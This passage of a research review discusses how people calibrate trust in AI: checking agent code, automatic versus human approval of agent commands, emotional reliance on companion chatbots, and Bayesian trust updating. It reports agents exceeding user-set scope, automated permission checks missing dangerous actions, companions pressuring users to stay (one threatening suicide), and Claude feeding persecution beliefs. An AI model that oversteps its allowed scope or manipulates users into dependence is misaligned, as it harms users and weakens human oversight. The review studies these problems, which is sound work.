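Programming knowledge seems to have mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People used to working with agents did no better than the rest. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in the hardest task and 75 per cent in the easiest.

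### How long a failure keeps people alert

A visible failure may make people check the next piece of work more carefully, but perhaps only the next one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. Overall, participants caught hidden defects about as often before they had seen a visible failure as afterwards, so the effect is not established and needs testing in a larger study.

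If the finding holds up, it is a clear case of poor calibration. One success is little evidence against a recent failure, and here participants could not tell a correct task from one with a hidden defect, because both passed the tests. They may have relaxed because of a result that was almost no evidence of whether the next one would be right.

Participants improved after the researchers showed them, three tasks in, which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36, and more of their checks were relevant. But their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant explained that the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People who expect a trap check more than they would at work, which is a problem for any study that relies on seeded errors.

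### Shortcuts

Developers often judge finished work by whether it passes its tests. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study "assumed the solution was correct" once it passed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same shortcut among the 17 experienced developers. Some also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and so paid less attention to what it did.

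Both shortcuts are reasonable up to a point. Code that fails its tests is usually wrong, so passing them is some evidence that the code is right, and an agent that has agreed on a plan may well follow it. How reliable the shortcuts are depends on what the tests cover and how closely the agent keeps to its plans. One of the 17 developers described an agent that made an important technical decision, then forgot it hours later and made a different one. Someone who had checked only the plan would have missed the change.

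In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 39 per cent of developers asked another agent or tool for a second opinion to understand an agent's work. A second agent's approval adds little if that agent misreads the requirements in the same way as the first. Asking the same agent to "check the code" is an even weaker check, unless the person can name what it should look for.

Deadlines push people to skip reading an agent's work. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and shipped it once a test had worked. Like the clerk with forty summaries to file, such a person relies on the agent because time is short.

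### Approving less and interrupting more

As people get used to agents, they more often let them work without asking for approval, but they also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's usage study of February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

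Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the interruptions count against reading the rise in automatic approval as simple complacency, because people who had stopped watching wouldn't interrupt.

However, the figures don't show that experienced users step in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These people were mostly directing the work, and someone can do that well and still miss a dangerous command that runs in a second. People who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up earlier,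 so the study can't show how much any one person changed.

People may have been right to give the agent more freedom. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Calibrated trust should grow as a system improves. To tell whether trust grew by the right amount, researchers would need to compare the mistakes people let through before and after the change.

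Automatic approval has since become a poor sign of trust, because users no longer have to choose it. Anthropic made the automatic check the default on several plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A user who leaves it on may have considered the risks carefully or never opened the settings.

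### Handing the check to another AI

The main argument for automatic review is that it catches more. The counts from Anthropic's test imply the following overlap between the testers and the automatic check.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

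Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the total blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that got past the automatic check. The automatic check worked as well late in a session as early on.

Anthropic also found a difference in real work, which avoids the artificial setting of the test. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Of the sessions with human approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose which method to use. If they kept approving by hand when working on riskier systems, those sessions would have contained more serious harm anyway.

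In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* therefore calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and the August announcement still advises people to review such changes themselves. Human approval looks poor in the later test because most of the testers weren't careful. A user who does read every request may be worse off switching to the automatic check.

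An AI checker also can't enforce limits that nobody has given it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic checks in three products approved between 54 and 93 per cent of out-of-scope actions when the user's request didn't state the limits, but far fewer when it did. If Irene says only "clear my inbox", she can't count on a checker to stop the agent from deleting messages from a supplier, all of which she keeps.

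A person who hands over the check therefore still has to decide what to trust. She now has to judge how well the checker works as well as the agent, and she will learn little from her own experience. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 11 per cent of those, it will let through about one dangerous action in every 18,000 actions. She could go for months without seeing a miss and conclude that there are none. For a better estimate she has to trust someone's tests, and at present these come largely from the company that sells the product. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points to the 11 per cent that the check let through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

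People may also cancel out the extra safety by giving agents more to do. Judging by the test, a dangerous command is about eight times as likely to get past a person as past the automatic check. A user who switched to the check and then let her agent take eight times as many equally risky actions would therefore let through about as many dangerous commands as before. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 per cent more packages of code changes, so their output has grown far less than eightfold. The number of actions behind each package may have grown faster.

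### Whether people can still step in

Mitchell and colleagues have a different objection to handing over more of the work. To intervene well, a person has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. She learns this by taking part in the work. If she sees only occasional requests, she has to judge them without that background, and over time she may also lose the skill to judge them. They conclude that developers should design agents around what a supervisor can understand and attend to, for example by adding pauses at important points, and that employers should rotate supervisors before they get tired.

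The argument draws on decades of automation research, but it comes from a position paper that doesn't test it by comparing people who use automatic review with people who approve each step. It is strongest against systems that leave people nothing to do until an emergency, and weaker as a defence of ordinary approval requests, because clicking "approve" dozens of times doesn't keep people informed either. Most of Anthropic's testers let a clearly dangerous command through even though they were formally in control of every step.

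Yan's experiment does not support the idea that automatic review makes people pay more attention by sending them fewer requests. People who saw only the 10 requests that the model had picked out approved 46 per cent of the overreaching ones, slightly more than the 40 per cent among people who saw all 18. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone, so having fewer requests might still help over a long working day. But passing a risky action to a person protects her only if she checks it properly, and the request has to give her a reason to do so.

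Human attention is probably most useful where an automatic check has the least information. Only the user knows which limits she cares about, and she is usually the best judge of whether a plan is what she wants. She can also check finished work against something the agent didn't write, as Irene could by comparing her tidy inbox with a list of unpaid suppliers. The user can do all of this without approving each deletion.

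It does help if mistakes are easy to undo. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were about having agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. Errors do less harm when they can be reversed, so by the checking rule, fewer actions need a check beforehand. If Irene's assistant moved old emails to a folder for a month instead of deleting them, she would only have to search for a minute after the supplier's call. She can't take back a payment or an email to a guest so easily, so she should still read those requests herself.

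## Emotional reliance on AI companions and general chatbots

Irene, the guesthouse owner, spends an evening talking to her assistant about her brother. She wants to feel better, rather than look up a fact or check a draft, and she expects the conversation to help. This is emotional reliance, which *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and help managing their feelings.

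Over-reliance on factual advice means accepting a wrong answer. A comforting reply can't be wrong in the same sense, and the habit of seeking comfort from an AI can do harm even if every reply is kind and sensible. The amount of use is also a poor standard. Nguyen and colleagues point out that someone would have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Two people can also spend the same time with a chatbot even though one enjoys it casually and the other depends on it to get through the day.

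Irene's trust can still be well or badly calibrated. She expects the conversations to be good for her, and she over-trusts the assistant if they do her less good than she expects. But "good for her" could mean at least four things: the conversations improve her well-being, they don't displace other people, she is free to stop, or she would approve of her reliance if she thought it over.

Two hypothetical people show where these standards differ. Martin, a 71-year-old widower, talks to a companion app every evening. He sees few people, enjoys the conversations and has no wish to change. Leila, a 23-year-old student, talks to hers for three hours a night. She has decided four times to stop, and each time she started again within a week.

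Emotional reliance can develop with general chatbots as well as companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, most of them using general chatbots. People who already have an AI companion may soon see a generic chatbot similarly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week, and by the third week their perceptions of it were converging with their perceptions of their own companions.

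### Well-being

Some users report large benefits. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey can't show how lonely they would have been without it. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports a study that found both a benefit and a cost.

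Martin says he is better off. Leila is harder to judge, because she may feel better during each conversation but worse over the year. Kirk and colleagues' experiment is useful here because it measured participants' mood after each conversation and their health after a month.

The researchers varied how friendly an AI was by using a steering vector, a set of numbers that strengthens one trait when added to a model's internal activity as it writes. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They multiplied the vector by five values from −1 to +1 to produce five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. The version at −1 was cold and formal, the one at 0 was the ordinary model, and the one at +1 showed the most relationship-seeking. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that friendliness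 rose in even steps from one version to the next and that all five were about equally coherent.

The 2,028 adults then each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or British politics), and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the AI once and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the friendly versions (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0) in the four-week trial.

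| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
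| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

Friendliness improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not extend to their health. The uncertainty interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so friendliness had no sizeable effect on average, good or bad.

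The people with cold versions also talked to an AI every day, so this result doesn't show that talking to an AI had no effect. The single-conversation trial offers a better comparison. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with about the same emotional health as those who had talked to the AI once, while people who discussed politics ended slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may do no direct harm but take the place of something more useful. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, and it would be surprising if discussing politics with a chatbot improved emotional health.

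The result is also weak evidence about Martin. The participants represented the general population, so many were presumably not lonely, and they talked briefly about topics the researchers had set. An average effect of zero could include a real benefit to a few isolated people and slight harm to others.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of the same split.

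People came to like the friendly versions less. Ratings of how engaging these versions were fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, shrinking the friendly versions' advantage from 11 points to 4. The researchers measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when conversations ended. This sadness grew in every group, by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier versions. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood.

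The evidence for wanting is less direct than the evidence for liking. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sorry that something is over without craving it. Participants could also say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took time, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-conversation trial. But on average, participants were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the cold ones, so their behaviour only partly supports the questionnaire results.

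For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose over a month while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of "dependency formation", but friendliness explains only a small part of it. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who had a friendly version than among those who had a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, which is closer to real companionship, the difference was about 9 points. The pattern doesn't show that anyone struggled to stop.

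Even so, the experiment exposes a problem with how companies train models. They often train on which answers people prefer within a single conversation, when friendliness appeals most. The version at +0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people liked the version at +1 less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 stood at about +0.28, and the closest of the five versions was the one at +0.5.

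### Time with other people

Martin's companion may be replacing time with people or time watching television. Only the first would violate a standard of no displacement, but his evenings look the same in both cases, so applying the standard requires knowing what he would do without the app.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations), saw people in person more often (by 0.18) and felt more supported (by 0.10). Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

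These people mostly did not use ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the conversation topics the researchers collected. Some said afterwards that they had asked family for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. So Irene's questions at breakfast, as well as her conversations in the evening, might lead her to see less of other people.

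The effect on loneliness is small, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to do without it probably didn't take part. A larger share dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent), though the researchers adjusted for this. When participants described their social lives during the longer break, about as many reported little or no change as reported an improvement.

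*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that those more involved with a chatbot had lower well-being, apparently because they saw less of other people. The result held without the 108 who had stopped using chatbots. It agrees with the deactivation experiment, but participants chose whether to use a companion, so some may have turned to one because they were already losing touch with others.

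Displacement of human contact is a reason for concern, but it is a poor definition of unhealthy reliance. A woman who talks to a chatbot instead of calling a brother who belittles her may be better off. Another user might talk to her AI companion only after her flatmates are asleep, when it displaces nobody, and still be unable to stop.

### Freedom to stop

Leila plainly fails this standard. Martin may pass it, but he has never tried to stop, so neither he nor anyone else knows.

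Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when a company updates their AI companion's personality. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues. But people also grieve for friends and dogs, so distress at losing a companion doesn't by itself show that the relationship was unhealthy. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a more useful distinction. It says that a meaningful bond can support a person's life, and that concern should begin when the person repeatedly finds it hard to adapt the bond, with serious consequences.

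Some researchers already speak of chatbot addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research by Karen Shen and colleagues on people whose chatbot use disrupts their daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design may be partly to blame. Petrova's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (2026) reports that the research, which drew on online forum posts, found three types of addiction that call for different ways of recovering. Forum posts can show what these problems are like, but not how common they are.

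A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, reached a more sceptical conclusion. According to Dolan, it examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none of this evidence establishes true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Addiction involves losing control, putting the habit ahead of other priorities, or carrying on despite harm. Liking a chatbot, confiding in it or using it often is not enough to establish either.

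Researchers often blur this distinction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, quotes one definition that combines excessive attachment with difficulty in stopping. That definition would cover both Martin's affection and Leila's failed attempts. By the stricter criteria, Kirk and colleagues' questions about sadness cover one part of attachment and do not test for addiction.

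Impram and Szabo's conclusion is about what researchers have shown so far. Their 12 studies are not an exhaustive set, and the records of their original search no longer exist. Even without a diagnosis, Leila has a problem and should get help, because she has tried to stop and can't.

The product also affects how free a user is to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how often this happens. It does show that a company that profits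 from long conversations can make leaving harder, so difficulty in leaving is not always a weakness in the user.

### Approval on reflection

A person reflectively endorses her reliance if she would still approve of it after thinking it over with the relevant facts in mind. Martin might conclude that his wife is dead, his friends live far away and he would rather spend his evenings like this than in silence. His reliance would then pass, even if his children find it sad. Leila has already thought hers over and disapproves, so it fails. Under this standard, unlike the others, two people with the same habits can get different verdicts because they want different things from their lives.

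It also has weaknesses. Martin's approval might rest on a mistake, such as believing that his companion misses him when he is away. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, using a friendly version of the AI for a month shifted people's view of it from tool toward friend by 14.5 points out of 100, and raised their belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points. Most still believed that it isn't.

A companion can also change what its user approves of. Friendly versions made people more interested in future AI companionship, so Martin may answer differently after a year of use than he would have before he began. Benk and Sokol raised the same problem about advice, noting that a conversation can change the preferences a person uses to judge it.

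Approval in the moment is a particularly poor guide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automatic, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

- by distorting her picture of reality, as when Claude confirmed stories of persecution;
- by replacing her value judgements, as when Claude declared someone in her life "toxic" or "narcissistic";
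- by leading her to act against her values, as when Claude wrote every word of her romantic messages and she sent them unchanged.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some users later regretted what they had done. People who sent messages Claude had drafted wrote "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

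The ratings and the regrets don't come from a study that followed the same people over time, so nobody knows how many satisfied users later changed their minds. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, and some people may want to defer and keep wanting to. But a thumbs-up doesn't show that a user would still approve after reflection.

Time away from AI might help people reconsider how much they want to use it, because they can compare life with and without it. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had taken the longer break reported spending less time with AI than the others, which may mean that some had reconsidered. But the difference was not significant in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared, so they may have cut down less than they believed.

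Endorsement on reflection comes closest of the four standards to what makes reliance healthy, but a person can't apply it well without knowing the facts that the other three depend on. Martin can't reasonably approve of his evenings with the app without some idea of whether they make him happier, whom he would otherwise see, and whether he could give them up. He would learn more about all three by going a week without the app than by using it for another month.

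### Signs of over-reliance in conversations

Researchers who have only a transcript can't ask the user what she would approve of, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance in what people write. They define over-reliance as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate over-reliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm that can result from the relationship with the AI.

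A group of 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated 114 conversation histories, and three to five people read each one. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63.2 per cent), and at least one harm appeared in 10.5 per cent.

Most of the first figure comes from behaviour that needn't be a problem. In 58 of the 72 histories, the user treated the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its experiences. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of private life. Martin would be counted for both behaviours after one evening. The behaviours closest to the definition were rare. Five users indicated that they had no need to talk to other people, and one showed signs of returning compulsively.

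The rare behaviours may also be the hardest to see in a transcript. Identifying compulsive return requires knowing when and how often someone comes back, but half of the 63 people with usable dates had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could detect the 14 behaviours. The models did reasonably well on 12 but never detected compulsive return or having no need for others. A company that used such a detector today would mostly find people like Martin and could miss people like Leila.

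Intense cases were concentrated among a few users. Five of the histories contained 61 per cent of the messages showing any of the behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend that companies respond to patterns that recur and build up rather than to a single affectionate message.

The most common type of severe disempowerment potential that Sharma and colleagues found, distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. These conversations most often involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance, according to Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*. Most users therefore probably never have one, while a few may have many. If they were instead spread evenly at a rate of one in 1,000, a person who had 1,000 conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The researchers could analyse only one conversation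 at a time, so they would miss reliance that grows over hundreds of conversations that each seem harmless.

### What developers want their models to do

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. In their view, Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support. They also warn against fixed rules, such as always recommending professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

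The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI also treats emotional over-reliance as a safety issue and trained ChatGPT to notice when someone uses it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people and professional help.

A model would probably treat Leila the same way under either approach, since she wants to stop and has flatmates she could talk to. It could treat Martin differently. His companion is his main source of emotional support, so a model trained as OpenAI describes would have reason to steer him towards other people. Under Anthropic's standard, it would matter whether he approves, on reflection, of how he spends his evenings. OpenAI's approach is easier for a model to follow, because Martin may mention that he talks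 to nobody else, but his considered view of his own life is much harder to infer from a chat. However, if he has been told many times to talk to other people and has nobody to ring, repeating the suggestion would only make the model less pleasant to talk to.

### Whether the models do it

OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, and Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

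There is little public evidence on how often they succeed. Sharma and colleagues found cases where Claude did not support people's own judgement. Some users called it "Master" or asked its permission for basic decisions, and in some conversations it scripted 50 to 100 or more romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. In the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The ratings ended before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, so they can't show whether it has helped.

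Other evidence suggests that models became more relationship-seeking, a trend in the wrong direction, at least until 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. A friendlier model does not necessarily encourage over-reliance, since it could also urge its user to see friends. But in the experiment, relationship-seeking increased people's sadness at parting and their wish for AI companionship without improving their health.

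Training may conflict with the written rules. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training so that a chatbot learns to give the ones people prefer. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to more disempowering answers. Like sycophancy, disempowering behaviour can persist because users reward it at the time.

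To check whether a model follows its developer's rules on reliance, outsiders would need to see many conversations with the same person, and companies hold nearly all of these. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research* that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. In 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, through a privacy-preserving tool. This is a useful start, but the researchers still depend on Anthropic for access.

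## How trust and skill change with repeated use

Someone who uses an AI system for months sees many of its successes and some of its failures, which should bring her trust closer to the system's trustworthiness. But she may never learn of other failures, and what she has learned goes out of date when the company changes the model. Long use can also weaken the skills she needs to judge the system's work.

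### How a rational user would learn

Suppose Irene, the guesthouse owner, starts using a new assistant and expects it to get about 80 per cent of its drafts right. She isn't very sure of this, so she gives it the same weight as having seen 10 drafts, 8 of them right. She then checks 21 drafts thoroughly and finds 20 right and 1 wrong. Her new estimate is:

(8 + 20) ÷ (10 + 21) = 28 ÷ 31, or about 90 per cent

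Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model, which applies Bayes' rule to repeated successes and failures. It assumes that the assistant's true success rate stays the same. The more weight she gives her starting belief, the less the evidence changes her estimate. If she had given that belief the weight of 100 drafts, the same evidence would have raised her estimate only to 83 per cent.

The order of the drafts does not affect her final estimate, but it does affect how much the wrong draft lowers it. Her estimate drops from 80 to 73 per cent if the wrong draft comes first, and from 93 to 90 per cent if it comes last.

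A failure should also change her estimate more than a success does. If her estimate is 80 per cent, one failure lowers it by 7.3 points, while one success raises it by 1.8. A sharp reaction to an error is therefore not irrational in itself, but her trust should also recover. In this example, four successes after an initial failure return her estimate to 80 per cent.

### What people do with the same evidence

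*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this model. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on ten questions in each of three tasks. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time when judging grammar, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

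The researchers measured how firmly each participant held their starting belief by asking what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Participants' beliefs then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model implied. At that rate, someone with Irene's starting belief would lower her estimate to about 76 per cent after a failure, instead of 73 per cent. The true shortfall may be smaller, because random error in people's answers to the hypothetical questions would tend to make their reactions look weaker than they were.

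Biswas and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion that found the opposite problem, in which a few visible errors lowered trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. Both findings can be true because the figure of one half is an average over all successes and failures. People who react too little to most outcomes may still overreact to a visible error.

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied learning outside the laboratory. For seven days, 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash could use an AI tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers who trusted the tool more before using it also trusted it more during the week. On the first day, drivers who earned about what it had estimated trusted it more than the others did. In the study's statistical model, this difference disappeared by about the fourth day because trust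 rose among drivers who had found the estimates wrong.

Trust could rise after wrong estimates without being badly calibrated, because the researchers counted an estimate as wrong whether a driver earned more or less than predicted. Drivers who earned more had little reason to trust the tool less. Drivers who disliked the tool may also have left, since only 34 of the 51 completed the week.

Early experience seemed to matter most. Three of the seven drivers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed said that the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the week. Another said he found it hard to trust the tool again after an estimate far from what he had expected. These are only a few people's accounts, but they fit the idea that early impressions have a lasting effect on trust.

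Drivers' trust in the tool rose over the week, but their reliance on it tended to fall. The study measured reliance by whether drivers planned to use the tool more or less the next day and whether they dropped out. Differences in trust accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in reliance.

*Algorithm Aversion*, a large field study of ridesharing drivers, found that drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to drive when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. This could be stubbornness, but a driver's experience is also evidence and may include information missing from the algorithm's data, such as a closed road.

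Lost trust may be slow to return partly because people who stop using a system stop learning about it. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer alone, so they could notice if it did well. But if Irene gives up on her assistant after two bad drafts, she won't find out that the next fifty would have been good.

### Errors that stay hidden

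Participants in that experiment learned the correct answer after every question, but outside experiments, people often count an answer as a success just because nothing seemed to go wrong.

Suppose a tenth of the drafts that Irene sends unchecked contain a wrong price. Some guests who are quoted too high a price complain, but others go elsewhere without telling her, and guests who are quoted too low a price book a room without mentioning it. If Irene hears about a quarter of the errors, then after 400 drafts she knows of 10 and counts the other 390 as right. Starting from the same belief as before, she now estimates that (8 + 390) ÷ (10 + 400), or 97 per cent, of drafts are right, when the true figure is 90 per cent.

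With more drafts, her estimate will approach 97.5 per cent and she will become more certain of a wrong figure. She would learn more by choosing 40 drafts at random and checking them thoroughly. If she found 4 wrong, her estimate would be (8 + 36) ÷ (10 + 40), or 88 per cent.

Unnoticed errors can also lead to more unnoticed errors. If Irene checks less because her estimate of the assistant's reliability has risen, she will find fewer errors, and her estimate will rise again even though the assistant hasn't improved.

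Professionals can miss a system's failures too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an AI model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model rated the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Routine use had not revealed this weakness. Doctors can notice when a warning contradicts what they see at the bedside, but they can't easily work out an error rate from one patient at a time.

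### When the model changes

Even an accurate record can mislead people once the company changes the model. Suppose Irene has thoroughly checked 310 drafts and found 280 right. An update then lowers the assistant's success rate to 75 per cent, and 15 of the next 20 drafts are right. If she adds these to the old record, her estimate falls only from 90.3 to 89.4 per cent. If she gives the old record a tenth of its weight, counting it as 28 right out of 31, her estimate falls to 84 per cent, which is still too high but much closer to the true rate.

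To choose the right discount, she would have to know how much the model had changed, and she may not know that it has changed at all. She could keep a set of 20 requests with known answers and rerun them from time to time. If she treated 5 or more wrong drafts as a warning, each test would have about a 59 per cent chance of detecting this fall to 75 per cent, and about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. A small test set can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy, but it will often miss a moderate one.

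An update can also make people's distrust outdated. Anyone at Anthropic who still judged Claude Code in December 2025 by its failures in August would probably have trusted it too little, because it had become much better at hard tasks.

No published experiment seems to have tracked people's trust through a real model update, so it is unclear how quickly users notice an update or whether announcing it helps.

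### From one task to another

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study carried some of their trust in the AI from each task to the next. For every 10 points more confident they were in the AI at the end of one task, they began the next 3 to 4 points more confident. This had a modest effect on reliance. The researchers estimated that someone who finished one task 60 points more confident than another person would start the next about 18 points more confident, which would raise their odds of letting the AI answer by about 40 per cent.

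The researchers count any carry-over of trust as irrational, because the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. That standard is too strict. Participants didn't know the accuracies were unrelated, and they could reasonably think that a system which does well at one task is somewhat more likely to do well at the next. They would be wrong only to carry over more trust than the similarity between the tasks justifies.

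The experiment doesn't show what happens to trust when people move between very different uses. For example, a programmer who gets good code from a chatbot might then ask it about a pain in his chest. The working code is some evidence that the model is capable, but much of it had first passed automatic tests, and nothing tests the medical answer before he reads it. He may still carry his trust in the code over to the medical answer.

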